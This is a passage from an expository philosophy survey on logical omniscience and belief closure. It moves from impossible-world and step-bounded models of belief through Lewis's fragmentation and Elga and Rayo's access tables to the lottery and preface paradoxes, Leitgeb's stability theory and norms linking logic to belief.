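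In Konolige's model, an agent can miss a consequence because she lacks either a rule or a premise. An interpreter who says that someone does not believe something also assumes something about what information she has. Konolige handled this with what he called circumscriptive ignorance, which involves limiting the information available to the agent. For example, to conclude that Emma has no idea where the car keys are, an interpreter has to assume that she has no relevant information he doesn't know about.

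### Worlds that only look possible

Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 model made believers omniscient, suggested a different solution in 1975. As Jago explains, Hintikka gave up the assumption that every world an agent leaves open is logically possible. People who have not worked out all the consequences of their beliefs may have to consider "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". For example, the students can leave open a world where the axioms of arithmetic are true and Fermat's Last Theorem is false. This is an impossible world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* defines as a way things could not have been. An agent still believes whatever is true in all the worlds she leaves open, but these now include impossible ones.

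Hintikka compared his impossible worlds to urns. Checking whether everyone admires someone takes two draws from an urn, one to pick a person and another to find somebody that person admires. In an ordinary world, the same people are available at every draw. In one of these impossible worlds, the contents of the urn change, but only after more draws than the agent's beliefs require her to consider. Someone whose beliefs require only two draws cannot tell this world from an ordinary one, so she may miss a consequence that requires three.

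This limits how far people can reason with words like "everyone" and "someone", but it does not help with Mina's puzzle. "If" and "not" work in the usual way in these worlds, so *modus ponens* never fails, and Mina again counts as believing p1000.

Other philosophers allow any set of sentences to count as a world. There is then a world where all of Mina's clues are true and p1 is not. If her beliefs don't rule out that world, she does not believe p1, let alone p1000. But someone can then also believe "it is a moose and it is ahead" without believing "it is a moose". Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, also objects that we learn nothing from these worlds about what sentences mean. Any two sentences differ in truth value at some world, so the content of a belief is no more than the sentence that expresses it.

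We need worlds whose contradictions are hard to spot. Lewis wrote in a letter to the logician Graham Priest that he could reason about subtly impossible situations but did not understand how to distinguish them from blatantly impossible ones.

### Are all impossible worlds obviously impossible?

Bjerring proved that, under certain assumptions, the distinction disappears. He considers only propositional logic, which deals with words like "not" and "if", and assumes the following:

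- A world is a complete set of sentences. For every sentence A in the language, it contains A or not-A.
- A world is impossible if no way of assigning truth and falsity to the simplest sentences makes all of its sentences true, given the usual truth tables.
- A world is blatantly impossible if it contains a contradictory pair, A and not-A, or if a single step leads from its sentences to such a pair.
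- The rules for these steps are standard ones such as *modus ponens*, with two adjustments. One step takes us from a conjunction to both of its parts, and one step takes us from "it is not the case that if A then B" to both A and not-B.

These assumptions imply that every impossible world is blatantly impossible. Suppose a complete world obeys the truth tables for "not" and "if" throughout. If we call a simple sentence true when the world contains it and false when it does not, then every sentence in the world is true, so the world is possible. An impossible world must therefore break one of the truth tables. For example, it might contain A, "if A then B" and not-B. A single use of *modus ponens* gives B, which contradicts not-B. The other ways of breaking the tables are just as easy to detect.

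Mina's puzzle illustrates the proof. Suppose a complete world contains all her clues but also not-p1000. One sentence in the series p1, p2 and so on must be the first whose negation is in the world. If that is p638, the world contains p637, "if p637 then p638" and not-p638, so one step of inference exposes the contradiction. Finding p638 may take a while, but Bjerring's definition counts only the inference, not the search.

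Excluding blatantly impossible worlds therefore excludes all impossible worlds, which makes Mina omniscient about propositional logic. But if we keep them, she may not believe even the easiest consequences. Allowing two or three steps in the definition of "blatantly" makes no difference, because every impossible world already counts as blatantly impossible when only one step is allowed.

Bjerring thinks completeness is the most promising assumption to give up. A partial world could contain Mina's clues and not-p1000, but neither p1 to p999 nor their negations. No single step would then expose a contradiction. But p1 is not true in this world, so if Mina leaves the world open as a possibility, she does not believe p1. We could add p1 to the world because it follows so easily, but then we would have to add p2 for the same reason, and eventually p1000. Bjerring and Skipper's collapse argument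 therefore applies to partial worlds too. Using partial worlds can rule out obvious contradictions without ensuring that people believe obvious consequences.

### Is there a fact about which step fails?

Jago accepts that people must sometimes fail to believe trivial consequences of their beliefs, and calls these failures "epistemic oversights". But he holds that it is never determinate that someone has made any particular oversight. He compares this to a row of colour samples that changes gradually from red to orange. The first is clearly red and the last clearly is not, but nobody can say where the red ones end. Similarly, Mina clearly believes p0 and clearly does not believe p1000, but we cannot point to any step in between and say that she missed an easy conclusion there.

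Bjerring and Skipper object that simple cases can have a definite answer. Suppose a machine believes only p0 and Mina's conditionals, and can use *modus ponens* just once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p1, which is not among them, so it determinately fails to believe p1. This seems right if a machine believes only what it has stored. But someone who allows tacit beliefs could question the description of the case, since p1 is the sort of thing the machine might believe tacitly.

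They also imagine asking a competent person about all the trivial consequences of her beliefs, one after another. She answers "yes" each time, so we have good reason to say she believes each one. Yet we know she must fail to believe at least one, so Jago has to explain where our reasoning went wrong. This objection seems weaker, because Bjerring and Skipper themselves think that asking someone a question can cause her to form the belief. Her answer may therefore be good evidence of what she believes now, but not of what she believed before she was asked.

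Another of their complaints is harder to answer. Even if it is indeterminate whether someone believed a consequence before we asked, this does not explain how she was able to say "yes" immediately. Bjerring and Skipper explain it by her ability to reason. For them, a competent agent need not already believe the trivial consequences of her beliefs, but she must be able to reach them within n steps, where n depends on the agent. They write Bp for "the agent believes p" and ⟨n⟩Bp for "the agent believes p after some n steps of reasoning". Their main principle is:

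If q follows from p and r within n steps, then Bp and Br imply ⟨n⟩Bq.

The same holds for any number of premises. If the agent needs some steps to reach the premises, we add those steps to the total. For example, if she can reach "p" in one step and "if p then q" in two, she can reach "q" in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

This allows Mina to be competent without being omniscient. She can reach p1 in one step and p10 in ten, but p1000 takes a thousand. If she can easily manage at most ten steps at a time, p11 is out of easy reach at first, but once she has concluded p10, she can start from there and reach p20. In the same way, someone can follow a long proof one page at a time without having believed its conclusion at the start.

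The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty. If Mina's clues had been about a row of dominoes, each set to knock over the next, she would have seen at once that the last would fall. *The problem of logical omniscience* (Estrup, 2025) instead models how much computation an agent's inferences require, given her task and her chosen strategy. This could explain why the dominoes are easier than the puzzle, although both chains contain a thousand conditionals.

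### The moose and the golf ball

These accounts differ about the driver. Suppose she explicitly believes that the animal is a moose, that if it is a moose it is over a metre tall, and that if it is over a metre tall it is larger than a golf ball. It follows by two uses of *modus ponens* that the animal is larger than a golf ball. A good account should imply that she believes this and that Mina does not believe p1000.

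| Account | Does the driver believe that the moose is larger than a golf ball? | Does Mina believe p1000? |
|---|---|---|
| Levesque's explicit belief | Only if the interpreter adds it | Only if the interpreter adds it |
| Awareness as understanding | Yes | Yes |
| Awareness as a list of sentences | Only if it is on the list | Only if it is on the list |
| Konolige's model with *modus ponens* | Yes | Yes |
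| Konolige's model with a limit of ten steps | Yes | No |
| Hintikka's urns | Yes | Yes |
| Worlds made of any sentences | Only if the interpreter adds it | Only if the interpreter adds it |
| Jago's indeterminacy | It is not determinate that she doesn't | No |
| Bjerring and Skipper | Not necessarily, but she could in two steps | Not necessarily, but she could in a thousand steps |

Only Konolige's model with a limit on steps gives the answers we want without anyone adding them by hand. But a limit of ten steps would also let Joe work out how many eggs he has. He could multiply 10 by 12 to get 120, multiply 3 by 12 to get 36, and add the results to get 156, which takes three steps if each calculation counts as one. Lowering the limit to two would exclude his belief and keep the driver's, but only because the premises we gave her make the derivation short. If we had instead given her beliefs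 about the heights of moose and golf balls in centimetres, she might also have needed three steps.

Bjerring and Skipper's account does not require a cut-off between belief and disbelief, but it treats Joe and the driver alike. Each could reach the conclusion in a few steps, and the account does not imply that the driver already believes hers. To show that she does, an interpreter needs other evidence, such as how astonished she would be to meet a moose that fitted in her pocket. The man had time to think before going out, so his ability to reach the conclusion may be enough to explain why he put on his jacket. The driver had only half a second to steer, so she may have had to rely on what she already believed.

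## Can one mind keep its beliefs apart?

People can rarely draw on all their beliefs at once, which is why Joe thought he was free on the night of Sarah's party. Fragmentation is the view that one agent has several bodies of belief, each guiding it in different circumstances. On this view, someone can miss an easy consequence of her beliefs because the premises belong to different bodies of belief and she has not yet put them together.

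### The street and the railway

Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), gave an example from his own life in Princeton. He used to believe three things:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east-west.
- The railway nearby runs roughly north-south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

Lewis once believed that a street ran roughly east-west, that a railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs entail that the directions differ by at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, which contradicts the third. Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs were in two overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. One contained his belief about the street's direction, the other contained his belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were roughly parallel. When he put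 the fragments together, he immediately decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment is closed under entailment. According to the street fragment, the street is within 20 degrees of east-west and the railway is within 20 degrees of the street, so the railway is within 40 degrees of east-west and does not run roughly north-south. According to the railway fragment, it does. Lewis counted a person as believing whatever is true according to at least one fragment, so by this standard he believed both that the railway ran roughly north-south and that it did not. But he did not believe the conjunction, because neither fragment implied it.

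An inference from a single premise stays inside the fragment that contains the premise, but an inference from several premises can mix fragments and lead to a conclusion that isn't true according to any of them. So on Lewis's view, belief is closed under entailment, logical equivalence and recognised entailment, but not under conjunction. Closure under *modus ponens* can also fail, if someone believes "p" in one fragment and "if p then q" in another.

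This helps with Cynthia, who had stored both that there was beer in her fridge and that there was none. The argument that she is the Pope needs both beliefs as premises. If they are in different fragments, she need not believe the conclusion.

Lewis accepted that there are other reasonable ways to count what a person believes. We could say that she believes only what is true according to every fragment. Her beliefs would then be closed under conjunction too, but Lewis would have had no belief that the street ran east-west, which seems wrong. Both ways of counting include commonplace beliefs, since Lewis presumably took it for granted in both fragments that streets stay where they are.

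Lewis's view does not help with Emma, though. Her belief that the car keys are nowhere in the house by itself entails that they are not in the second drawer. If each fragment is closed under entailment, she believes this too.

### Information for one task but not another

Lewis's fragments disagreed with each other, but fragments can also differ because one contains information that another lacks. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare an ordinary phone book with a reverse phone book, which lists the same entries by number. Hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books because they made it quick to look up whose number it was. An ordinary phone book contains the same information, but finding it there would have taken hours.

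Human memory can be like this. Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If you ask him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. But if you ask him who lives in 23-H, he can't think of her name.

Elga and Rayo also ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people have to think for a while, and some give up. But if somebody had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they could have replied that they knew that already. An *access table* for someone who is stuck on the puzzle might look like this:

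| Task | Is it available to her that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt"? |
|---|---|
| Writing "dreamt" in an essay | Yes |
| Answering "Is 'dreamt' an English word ending in 'mt'?" | Yes |
| Answering "Which English word ends in 'mt'?" | No |

Each row pairs a kind of situation with the information the agent can use in it. An interpreter predicts that she will do what would satisfy her desires if that information were correct. When she finally thinks of "dreamt", the last "no" becomes a "yes". Elga and Rayo doubt that she has acquired any new information. They think she already had the information and can now use it for another task.

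An interpreter can fill in the table without knowing which beliefs the agent has stored. Elga and Rayo borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to people who want a book quickly and may not care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand.

Access tables can also describe a conflict more precisely than ordinary talk about belief. Suppose a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. If we say only that she believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he did not, we don't distinguish her from a second witness who picks out beardless men and helps draw bearded ones. The police should expect different things from the two witnesses.

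Elga and Rayo think the relation between access tables and beliefs is too messy for a simple rule like Lewis's, on which people believe whatever is available to them in at least one situation. As a rough guide, they follow Schwitzgebel and attribute a belief to someone if her access table predicts enough of the dispositions that people associate with it. This gives sensible results for the cyclists who deny that they begin a turn by steering the other way. The information is available to them for turning but not for explaining how to turn, so they have few of the relevant dispositions. The person stuck on the puzzle has many more, since she can spell "dreamt" and would agree at once that it ends in "mt".

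### Beliefs as answers to questions

Jack can tell you different things about his neighbour depending on which question you ask. Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek hold that to believe a proposition is to have it as an answer to a question one is responsive to.

Kipper and colleagues explain how this works in terms of possible worlds. A question divides the worlds into cells, and two worlds are in the same cell if the complete answer to the question is the same in both. An agent who has a view on the question has ruled out some of the cells. She believes a proposition relative to the question if it meets two conditions:

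1. It is an answer to the question, which means that no cell contains both worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false.
2. It is true in every cell that she has not ruled out.

Hintikka's model had only the second condition. The first makes a difference to King William III, who believed that England could avoid war with France but did not believe that it could avoid nuclear war with France. We need three worlds:

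| World | Can England avoid war with France? | Can England avoid nuclear war with France? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no |

There is no world where England can avoid war but not nuclear war, because avoiding war is one way to avoid nuclear war. The two questions divide the worlds differently:

Can England avoid war? {1} | {2, 3}

Can England avoid nuclear war? {1, 2} | {3}

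William has ruled out worlds 2 and 3. In world 1 England can avoid nuclear war, so Hintikka's model implies that William believes it can. But worlds 2 and 3 are in the same cell of William's question, and "England can avoid nuclear war" is true in world 2 and false in world 3. That claim is therefore not an answer to his question, so he does not believe it relative to that question. He also has no view on the question about nuclear war, because he lacks the concept.

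A modern historian might ask which kinds of war England could have avoided. This question puts each world in its own cell: {1} | {2} | {3}. If she rules out worlds 2 and 3, she believes both that England could have avoided war and that it could have avoided nuclear war.

So a person also believes what her belief entails if the conclusion answers the same question as the belief. Someone who believes that it is 8:30 pm has answered the question "What time is it?", and "It is evening" is a less precise answer to that question. She therefore believes that it is evening.

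This might explain why we credit the driver, but not Emma, with a belief she has never considered. If Emma's question is whether the keys are in the house, one cell contains all the worlds where they are in the house. The keys are in the second drawer in some of these worlds and under the sofa in others, so "The keys are not in the second drawer" is not an answer to her question. If the driver's question is how big the object in her lane is, then "larger than a golf ball" is an answer, as long as she divides the possible sizes finely enough.

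But if the driver's question is only whether the thing is big enough to hurt her, worlds where it is a squirrel and worlds where it is a marble fall in the same cell, and "larger than a golf ball" is no longer an answer. So whether she has the belief depends on which question we assign to her.

Hoek describes a web of questions in which common themes connect a person's beliefs, whereas fragmentation would suggest that people keep their answers in isolated compartments. He thinks the web explains why some conclusions are hard to reach. People may lack the concepts to ask the right question, as William did. A question may be too big for them to cope with, or they may not realise which question would help.

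### What decides which beliefs go together?

Fragments raise the same difficulty as the driver's question. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that we can identify a person's fragments only from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Suppose someone asks why Lewis once gave directions as if Nassau Street ran east-west, and we say that his street fragment was active. Norby thinks that for a fragment to be active is just for it to guide what the person does. If so, the explanation amounts to this:

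1. Someone who believes p will act as if p is true when the fragment that contains p is active.
2. That fragment is active when she is disposed to act as if its contents, including p, are true.
3. So someone who believes p will act as if p is true when she is disposed to act as if p is true.

This predicts nothing.

Norby doubts that fragments match divisions that psychologists have discovered independently, though it would help if they did. For example, people seem to have separate memory systems for animals and tools. But a picture of an octopus may remind someone of what she knows about octopuses without reminding her of what she knows about spiders, although both memories belong to the animal system. Psychologists could learn which cues bring back which memories and use this to predict what people will do. Norby thinks they would then have no need to mention fragments.

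An interpreter could also use fragments to excuse any inconsistency. Suppose a man tells his neighbours that the ice on the pond is too thin to skate on, and then skates on it. The interpreter could say that the man has one fragment for talking and another for skating, and could add a third if he refuses to skate the next day.

Elga and Rayo agree that a table with too many rows would merely list what an agent does. So they want rows fine enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description of her. Like dispositionalists, they do not claim to describe the agent's internal workings, so the rows need not correspond to parts of her mind.

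This standard is vague, but it lets an interpreter make predictions. Someone who has seen the witness pick a bearded man from one line-up can predict that she will pick a bearded man from the next. If she doesn't, the table was wrong. The skater's three fragments allow no such predictions, since each covers only one occasion. An interpreter can also test for fragmentation by seeing how someone reacts when the conflicting beliefs are brought together, since Lewis changed his mind as soon as he put his own together. If a neighbour reminds the skater of what he said about the ice and he hurries back to the bank, his beliefs may well have been fragmented, but if he just laughs, he was probably lying to keep the pond to himself.

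Questions may be easier to identify than fragments. Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, holds that people face questions when they make choices, and that what they do depends on their answers. An interpreter might therefore work out the question from the choice, before seeing what the person does. The driver has to choose between staying in her lane and leaving it, so she needs to know what is in each lane. But this does not settle how finely she distinguishes sizes, so it leaves open whether she has a belief about golf balls.

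Norby also objects that acting on a proposition in some circumstances is not enough for believing it. Suppose a woman complains that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. Her friend knows that the tooth isn't gold, but talks as if it were to keep the conversation moving. This is a problem for anyone who thinks belief only requires being disposed to act on a proposition in one kind of situation. It is less of a problem for Elga and Rayo, because the friend has few of the other dispositions that go with believing the tooth is gold. For example, he would not tell the police to look for a man with a gold tooth.

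### Missing consequences within one fragment

Lewis, Elga and Rayo, and Yalcin all keep some form of closure within each fragment, row or question. Kipper and colleagues object that people miss consequences there too. For example, the question "What is the security code on Chip's card?" has a thousand possible answers, from 000 to 999. Of these, 168 are prime, so "The code is prime" is a partial answer to the question. Chip believes that the code is 107, which is prime, so closure within the question implies that he believes the code is prime. But Chip could know his code by heart, wonder whether it was prime, and have no idea.

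Joe's eggs raise the same problem. Suppose his question is how many cartons are in the box and how many eggs are in each, and that every carton holds the same number. The box contains 156 eggs in twelve of the question's cells, including the one with thirteen cartons of twelve. So "There are 156 eggs" answers his question, and he must believe it. A defender could reply that Joe has not yet combined his separate questions about the number of cartons and the number of eggs in a carton. But he can surely think "thirteen cartons of twelve" before he multiplies.

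Yalcin's explanation for why people fail to see consequences of their beliefs is that it is hard to distinguish many possibilities. Kipper and colleagues reply that chess players can take in a position much more easily than they can tell whether it contains a forced checkmate. They measure the size of a question in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle it. They estimate that "Where are the pieces?" takes about 133 bits, whereas "Is there a forced checkmate?" takes only one. The checkmate question is hard because of the time it takes to work out the answer.

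Schwarz still finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds. He once overlooked an easy checkmate, and he thinks he had the information he needed but could not access it. He doubts that he had left open some impossible situation in which his move was safe. Soysal replies that a chess player trying to win can have the rules and the position in a single belief state, and that explaining every failure of this kind by fragmentation is ad hoc.

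In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) try to account for such failures by combining access tables with Stalnaker's idea that people may not know what sentences express. "And" could have had a different meaning, so there are possible worlds where the sentence "It is sunny and windy" is true but "It is sunny" is not. Someone has the information that rules out these worlds when she attends to "It is sunny" and "It is windy", but she may lack it when she attends to something else. For each obvious entailment, a logically competent person has the relevant information in some row of her table. She need not have all of it in any one row, so she need not be logically omniscient.

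Elga and Rayo apply this to the logician Gottlob Frege, just before Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him his system was inconsistent. Frege understood his system and could see each obvious step when he attended to it, but he had not attended to the case Russell pointed out. Similarly, Mina may have each of her thousand clues available when she looks at it, without ever having all of them available at once.

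*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* adapts an objection from Bjerring and Tang. Suppose sentence s1 obviously entails s2, and s2 obviously entails s3, but s1 does not obviously entail s3. If someone can recognise both obvious entailments in the same situation, the table's row for that situation leaves open only worlds where s2 is true if s1 is, and s3 is true if s2 is. In all of these worlds, s3 is true if s1 is. So the table predicts that she will also recognise that s1 entails s3, but she may not.

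Elga and Rayo could say that checking each entailment is a separate task, with its own row. But this is plausible only if she cannot keep both entailments in mind together. They also discuss an example from Dogramaci in which a person fails to make a calculation about two sentences that she does have in mind together. A poker player is wondering whether the next card from a full pack will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. There are four aces and thirteen hearts, and one card is both, so the probability of an ace or a heart is:

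4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52

If the player has the correct credences in "an ace", "a heart" and "an ace and a heart", their model requires her to have a credence of exactly 16/52 in "an ace or a heart". Elga and Rayo accept that this is often too demanding. They call the model a simplification, and expect that what is obvious to real people will be too messy to capture in a short mathematical rule.

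Kipper and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up closure within a question. On their account, a person believes something if, in circumstances normal for that belief, she is disposed to use a procedure that makes her act on it, usually quickly. Chip has a quick procedure for producing his code but not for telling whether it is prime. Most people work out that 294 is divisible by 6 partly by checking that it is divisible by 2, so they believe both. Someone who has memorised the multiples of 6 might believe only that 294 is divisible by 6.

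The same procedure often supports many beliefs, which would explain why someone who believes that a moose is larger than a golf ball usually also believes that a moose is larger than a bottle cap. But to say which consequences of a person's beliefs she also believes, an interpreter would have to know which procedures she uses and decide which circumstances are normal. Suppose Chip can recognise his code, 107, in a list but cannot recall it without one. Whether he believes that his code is 107 then depends on whether having a list counts as normal.

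## Do beliefs held with less than certainty add up?

Lewis failed to combine his beliefs about the street and the railway because he kept them in separate fragments. Someone who has two beliefs in mind at once can also decline to combine them if she is not quite certain of either. Suppose a traveller has a credence of 0.92 that her flight will leave on time and the same credence that the hotel has kept her room. If the two are independent, her credence that both are true should be 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.846.

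On the threshold view, a person believes something when her credence in it reaches some fixed level. *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) traces the idea to John Locke, and many philosophers call it the Lockean thesis. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the traveller is 0.92 confident that her flight will be on time and 0.92 confident that she has a room. She believes each claim but does not believe that both are true. This result depends on how the two risks are related. If the same storms would cause both problems and nothing else would, she can be 0.92 confident that both will go well. If the two never go wrong on the same day, her confidence can only be 1 − 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.84.

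Closure is easier to defend when there is only one premise. A moose is an animal, so if the driver is 0.95 confident that there is a moose ahead, she should be at least that confident that there is an animal ahead. She should probably be more confident, since it might be a horse. In general, if p entails q, then q is at least as probable as p, so if p reaches the threshold, q does too.

This brings back the problem of Joe's eggs, because it applies even when the entailment is hard to see. To avoid requiring logical omniscience, Dogramaci builds on Ian Hacking's suggestion that we need to treat a logical truth as certain only when we know it is one. With a similar restriction on entailments, Joe can be sure of the thirteen cartons and have no opinion about whether there are 156 eggs. The threshold view alone explains why someone may believe each of several claims but not their conjunction,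 but it doesn't explain why people miss what follows from a single belief.

### The lottery and the preface

In 1961, Henry Kyburg used a lottery to show that the threshold view conflicts with closure under conjunction. *Against Belief Closure* gives a version with 1,000 tickets, exactly one winner and a threshold of 0.999:

1. Each ticket has a probability of 999/1,000 = 0.999 of losing, so it is rational to believe of each one that it will lose.
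2. If rational belief is closed under conjunction, it is rational to believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
3. But one ticket is certain to win, so the probability that they will all lose is 0.

Raising the threshold to 0.9999 does not help, because the same argument works with 10,000 tickets. A threshold of 1 would block the argument, but then the driver would believe almost nothing, since she cannot be certain even that the moose is not made of paper.

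Defenders of the threshold view usually give up closure under conjunction. They can then use lotteries to find out how confident someone must be to believe something. For example, if she believes that her ticket will lose when there are 100 tickets but not when there are 50, her threshold is above 0.98 and no higher than 0.99.

People seldom need opinions about every ticket in a lottery, but Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, found a similar problem in ordinary life. An author believes each statement in the main text of her new book. Readers have found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. This seems sensible and honest, but her beliefs cannot all be true, because if every statement in the main text is true, the one in the preface is false.

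Makinson did not use probabilities, but they help explain how the author got into this position. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and she is 0.99 confident of each. The probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the threshold for belief is 0.9, she believes every claim but not their conjunction. She does not yet believe that the book contains a mistake, since she is only 0.63 confident that it does. With 230 such claims, the probability of at least one mistake would pass 0.9, and she would believe that the book contains one.

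The claims in a real book are not independent. If the author has misdated a treaty, for example, several later claims may be wrong as well. Because mistakes cluster in this way, an entirely correct book tends to be more likely than the calculation suggests. But the claims would have to be very strongly connected for her to be confident that a long book had no mistakes.

### How far to trust a chain of consequences

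An interpreter who cannot tell how a person's doubts are related can still work out how much they could matter. Call the probability that a proposition is false its uncertainty. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This gives a rule that the logician Ernest Adams made well known:

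uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

For example, if three premises each have a probability of 0.98, their uncertainties add up to 0.06, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.94. Adams and Levine note that arguments with two, three or four premises, like most in textbooks, are therefore unlikely to lead from probable premises to a very improbable conclusion. The lottery leads to one only because it has a thousand premises, each with an uncertainty of 0.001, which together add up to 1.

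The sum of the premises' uncertainties is only an upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty. Suppose the driver is 0.98 confident in each of three premises: the animal is a moose; if it is a moose, it is over a metre tall; and if it is over a metre tall, it is larger than a golf ball. The rule guarantees a probability of at least 0.94 that the animal is larger than a golf ball, but she should be almost certain of it, because any other animal she might have mistaken for a moose would also be larger than a golf ball.

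In a long chain of inferences, the guaranteed minimum credence falls gradually to zero. Suppose Mina's thousand conditionals came from witnesses instead of a puzzle, and she was 0.999 confident of each of them and of p0. Her credence in p99, which depends on 100 premises, should then be at least 0.9. The minimum is 0.899 for p100 and zero for p1000. She could reasonably stop believing the conclusions somewhere along the chain without making a mistake at any step. In the original puzzle, though, she can take the clues as given, so her failure to believe p1000 has to do with the work of deriving it, not with doubt.

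An interpreter may also be unsure what the agent believes. Suppose he is 0.98 sure of each of three things: that she believes p, that she believes "if p then q", and that she has inferred q if she believes both. Then he can be at least 0.94 sure that she believes q. To extend this to r, he has to assume, with the same confidence, that she believes "if q then r" and that she has made this inference too, so each new link lowers the minimum by another 0.04. After twelve links the minimum is only 0.5, even if she is completely certain of everything she believes. If he sees her act on one of the intermediate conclusions, he can restart the calculation from that conclusion.

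This also answers the common objection that people could not reason without closure under conjunction. The driver swerved left because she combined her belief about the moose with her belief that the left lane was clear. If she was 0.98 confident of each, she should have been at least 0.96 confident that both were true, which is high enough to act on. *Reasoning without the conjunction closure* develops a method of this kind. It uses levels of confidence to let people reason with conjunctions in ordinary cases without assuming that they can safely combine any number of beliefs.

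### Can a theory of belief keep conjunction?

Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep both closure under conjunction and a link between belief and high credence. According to his stability theory, a rational person's credence in what she believes has to be stable as well as high. It must stay above one half when she learns anything compatible with everything she believes.

As in Hintikka's model, a person leaves some possibilities open and believes whatever is true in all of them. When there are finitely many possibilities, her beliefs are stable if each one she leaves open is more probable than all those she has ruled out put together. (They are also stable if the ones she has ruled out have no probability at all.) For example, Emma is looking for her car keys, and her credences are:

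- 0.70 that they are in the car
- 0.25 that they are in her office
- 0.05 that they are in the house.

She can rule out the house, because each of the other two places is more probable than 0.05. If she then searches the car and finds nothing, her credence that the keys are not in the house falls to 0.25/0.30 = 0.83, still well above one half. At a threshold of 0.9, her beliefs are closed under conjunction.

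Some other thresholds would not work. At a threshold of 0.72, Emma would believe that the keys were not in the house (0.95) and that they were not in the office (0.75). But she would not believe that they were in the car (0.70), even though this follows from the other two beliefs. Leitgeb therefore lets the threshold depend on the person's credences.

The drawback is that her beliefs also depend on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose Emma's office has ten drawers and she starts to consider each one separately, with a credence of 0.025 that the keys are in it. If she then learnt that the keys were either in the third drawer or in the house, she would think the house twice as likely as the drawer. At a threshold of 0.9, she can no longer believe that the keys are not in the house, although she is still 0.95 confident that they are not.

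The same thing happens in the lottery. If someone distinguishes only between ticket 17 winning and losing, she can believe that it will lose. If she distinguishes between all 1,000 possible winners, they are all equally probable, so she cannot rule any of them out. This avoids the contradiction, and Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on which possibilities someone distinguishes. But it makes an interpreter's job harder, because he has to know which possibilities Emma distinguishes as well as how confident she is. Theories that make belief relative to a question raise much the same problem.

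In *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, Staffel (2015) objects that stability is the wrong criterion for rational belief. Many philosophers think it is irrational to believe outright that a lottery ticket will lose, or to believe anything on purely statistical evidence, however one divides the possibilities. Stability alone does not rule out such beliefs, and Staffel argues that if Leitgeb adds conditions that do, the explanation of why they are irrational will come entirely from those conditions.

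Suppose a bus hit a parked car, and 95% of the buses in town are blue. Most people would hesitate to believe on that basis alone that the bus was blue. But they might well believe a witness who said it was blue, even if such witnesses are right only 95% of the time. If the credence is 0.95 in both cases, belief must require something besides high credence.

Martin Smith proposes that evidence justifies a belief when it would take a special explanation for the belief to be false despite the evidence. If the witness was wrong about the colour, there should be some explanation, such as poor light or a lie. If the bus was one of the 5% that are not blue, or if ticket 17 wins, no such explanation is needed. Justification of this kind is closed under conjunction, because a conjunction is false only if one of its parts is, and that would already need explaining. The theory handles the lottery well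 but has an odd result for the preface. If the author has this kind of justification for each of her 100 claims, she has it for all of them together, so she may believe that her book contains no mistakes while giving this a probability of 0.37.

An interpreter can answer this question differently for different purposes. To predict whether the author will bet that her book is free of mistakes, he needs to know her credence that it is. To explain why she tells a reader the date of a treaty without hesitating, it may be enough that she takes the date for granted. She can take each claim in the book for granted when asked about it and still refuse the bet.

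### Ought people to believe what follows?

These problems also affect what people ought to believe. Principles of logic say what follows from what, but they do not mention belief. Getting from one to the other requires what John MacFarlane calls a bridge principle, which, as Steinberger (2017) explains in *Consequence and normative guidance*, is a general principle connecting entailment with norms of reasoning. In an unpublished but widely cited paper of 2004, MacFarlane compared many candidates. Four of them, for a case where p entails q, are:

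- If you believe p, you ought to believe q.
- You ought either to believe q or not to believe p.
- You ought not to believe p while disbelieving q.
- You have a reason either to believe q or not to believe p.

The principle that anyone who believes p ought to believe whatever p entails is too strong. Since p entails itself, the principle implies that people ought to believe whatever they already believe, however foolish. The other three principles allow someone to give up p instead, as Beth could give up her belief about the culprit's height.

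The principle that people ought either to believe q or not to believe p, when p entails q, is still demanding, because most consequences are too hard to find or too dull to be worth believing. We could restrict the principle to consequences that the person knows about. MacFarlane objects that this makes ignorance of logic an advantage, since the less someone knows about what follows from her beliefs, the freer she is to believe what she likes. He favours combining the two weaker principles that people ought not to disbelieve what follows from their beliefs, and that they have a reason either to believe it or to give up one of the beliefs it follows from. That reason can be outweighed, for example when they have better things to think about.

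Even the ban on disbelieving consequences is a problem for the author if it extends to what follows from many premises together. If her book is long enough, she believes every claim in it and disbelieves their conjunction, though she knows that the conjunction follows. John N. Williams (1987), in *The Preface Paradox Dissolved*, describes the difficulty as an apparent duty to give up a belief that she has a right to keep. She has no reason to give up any particular claim rather than another, and if she withdrew them all she would have no book. Makinson tentatively concluded that each of her beliefs is rational but the whole collection is not. He admitted the perhaps unwelcome consequence that she must change some of her beliefs if she wants a rational set.

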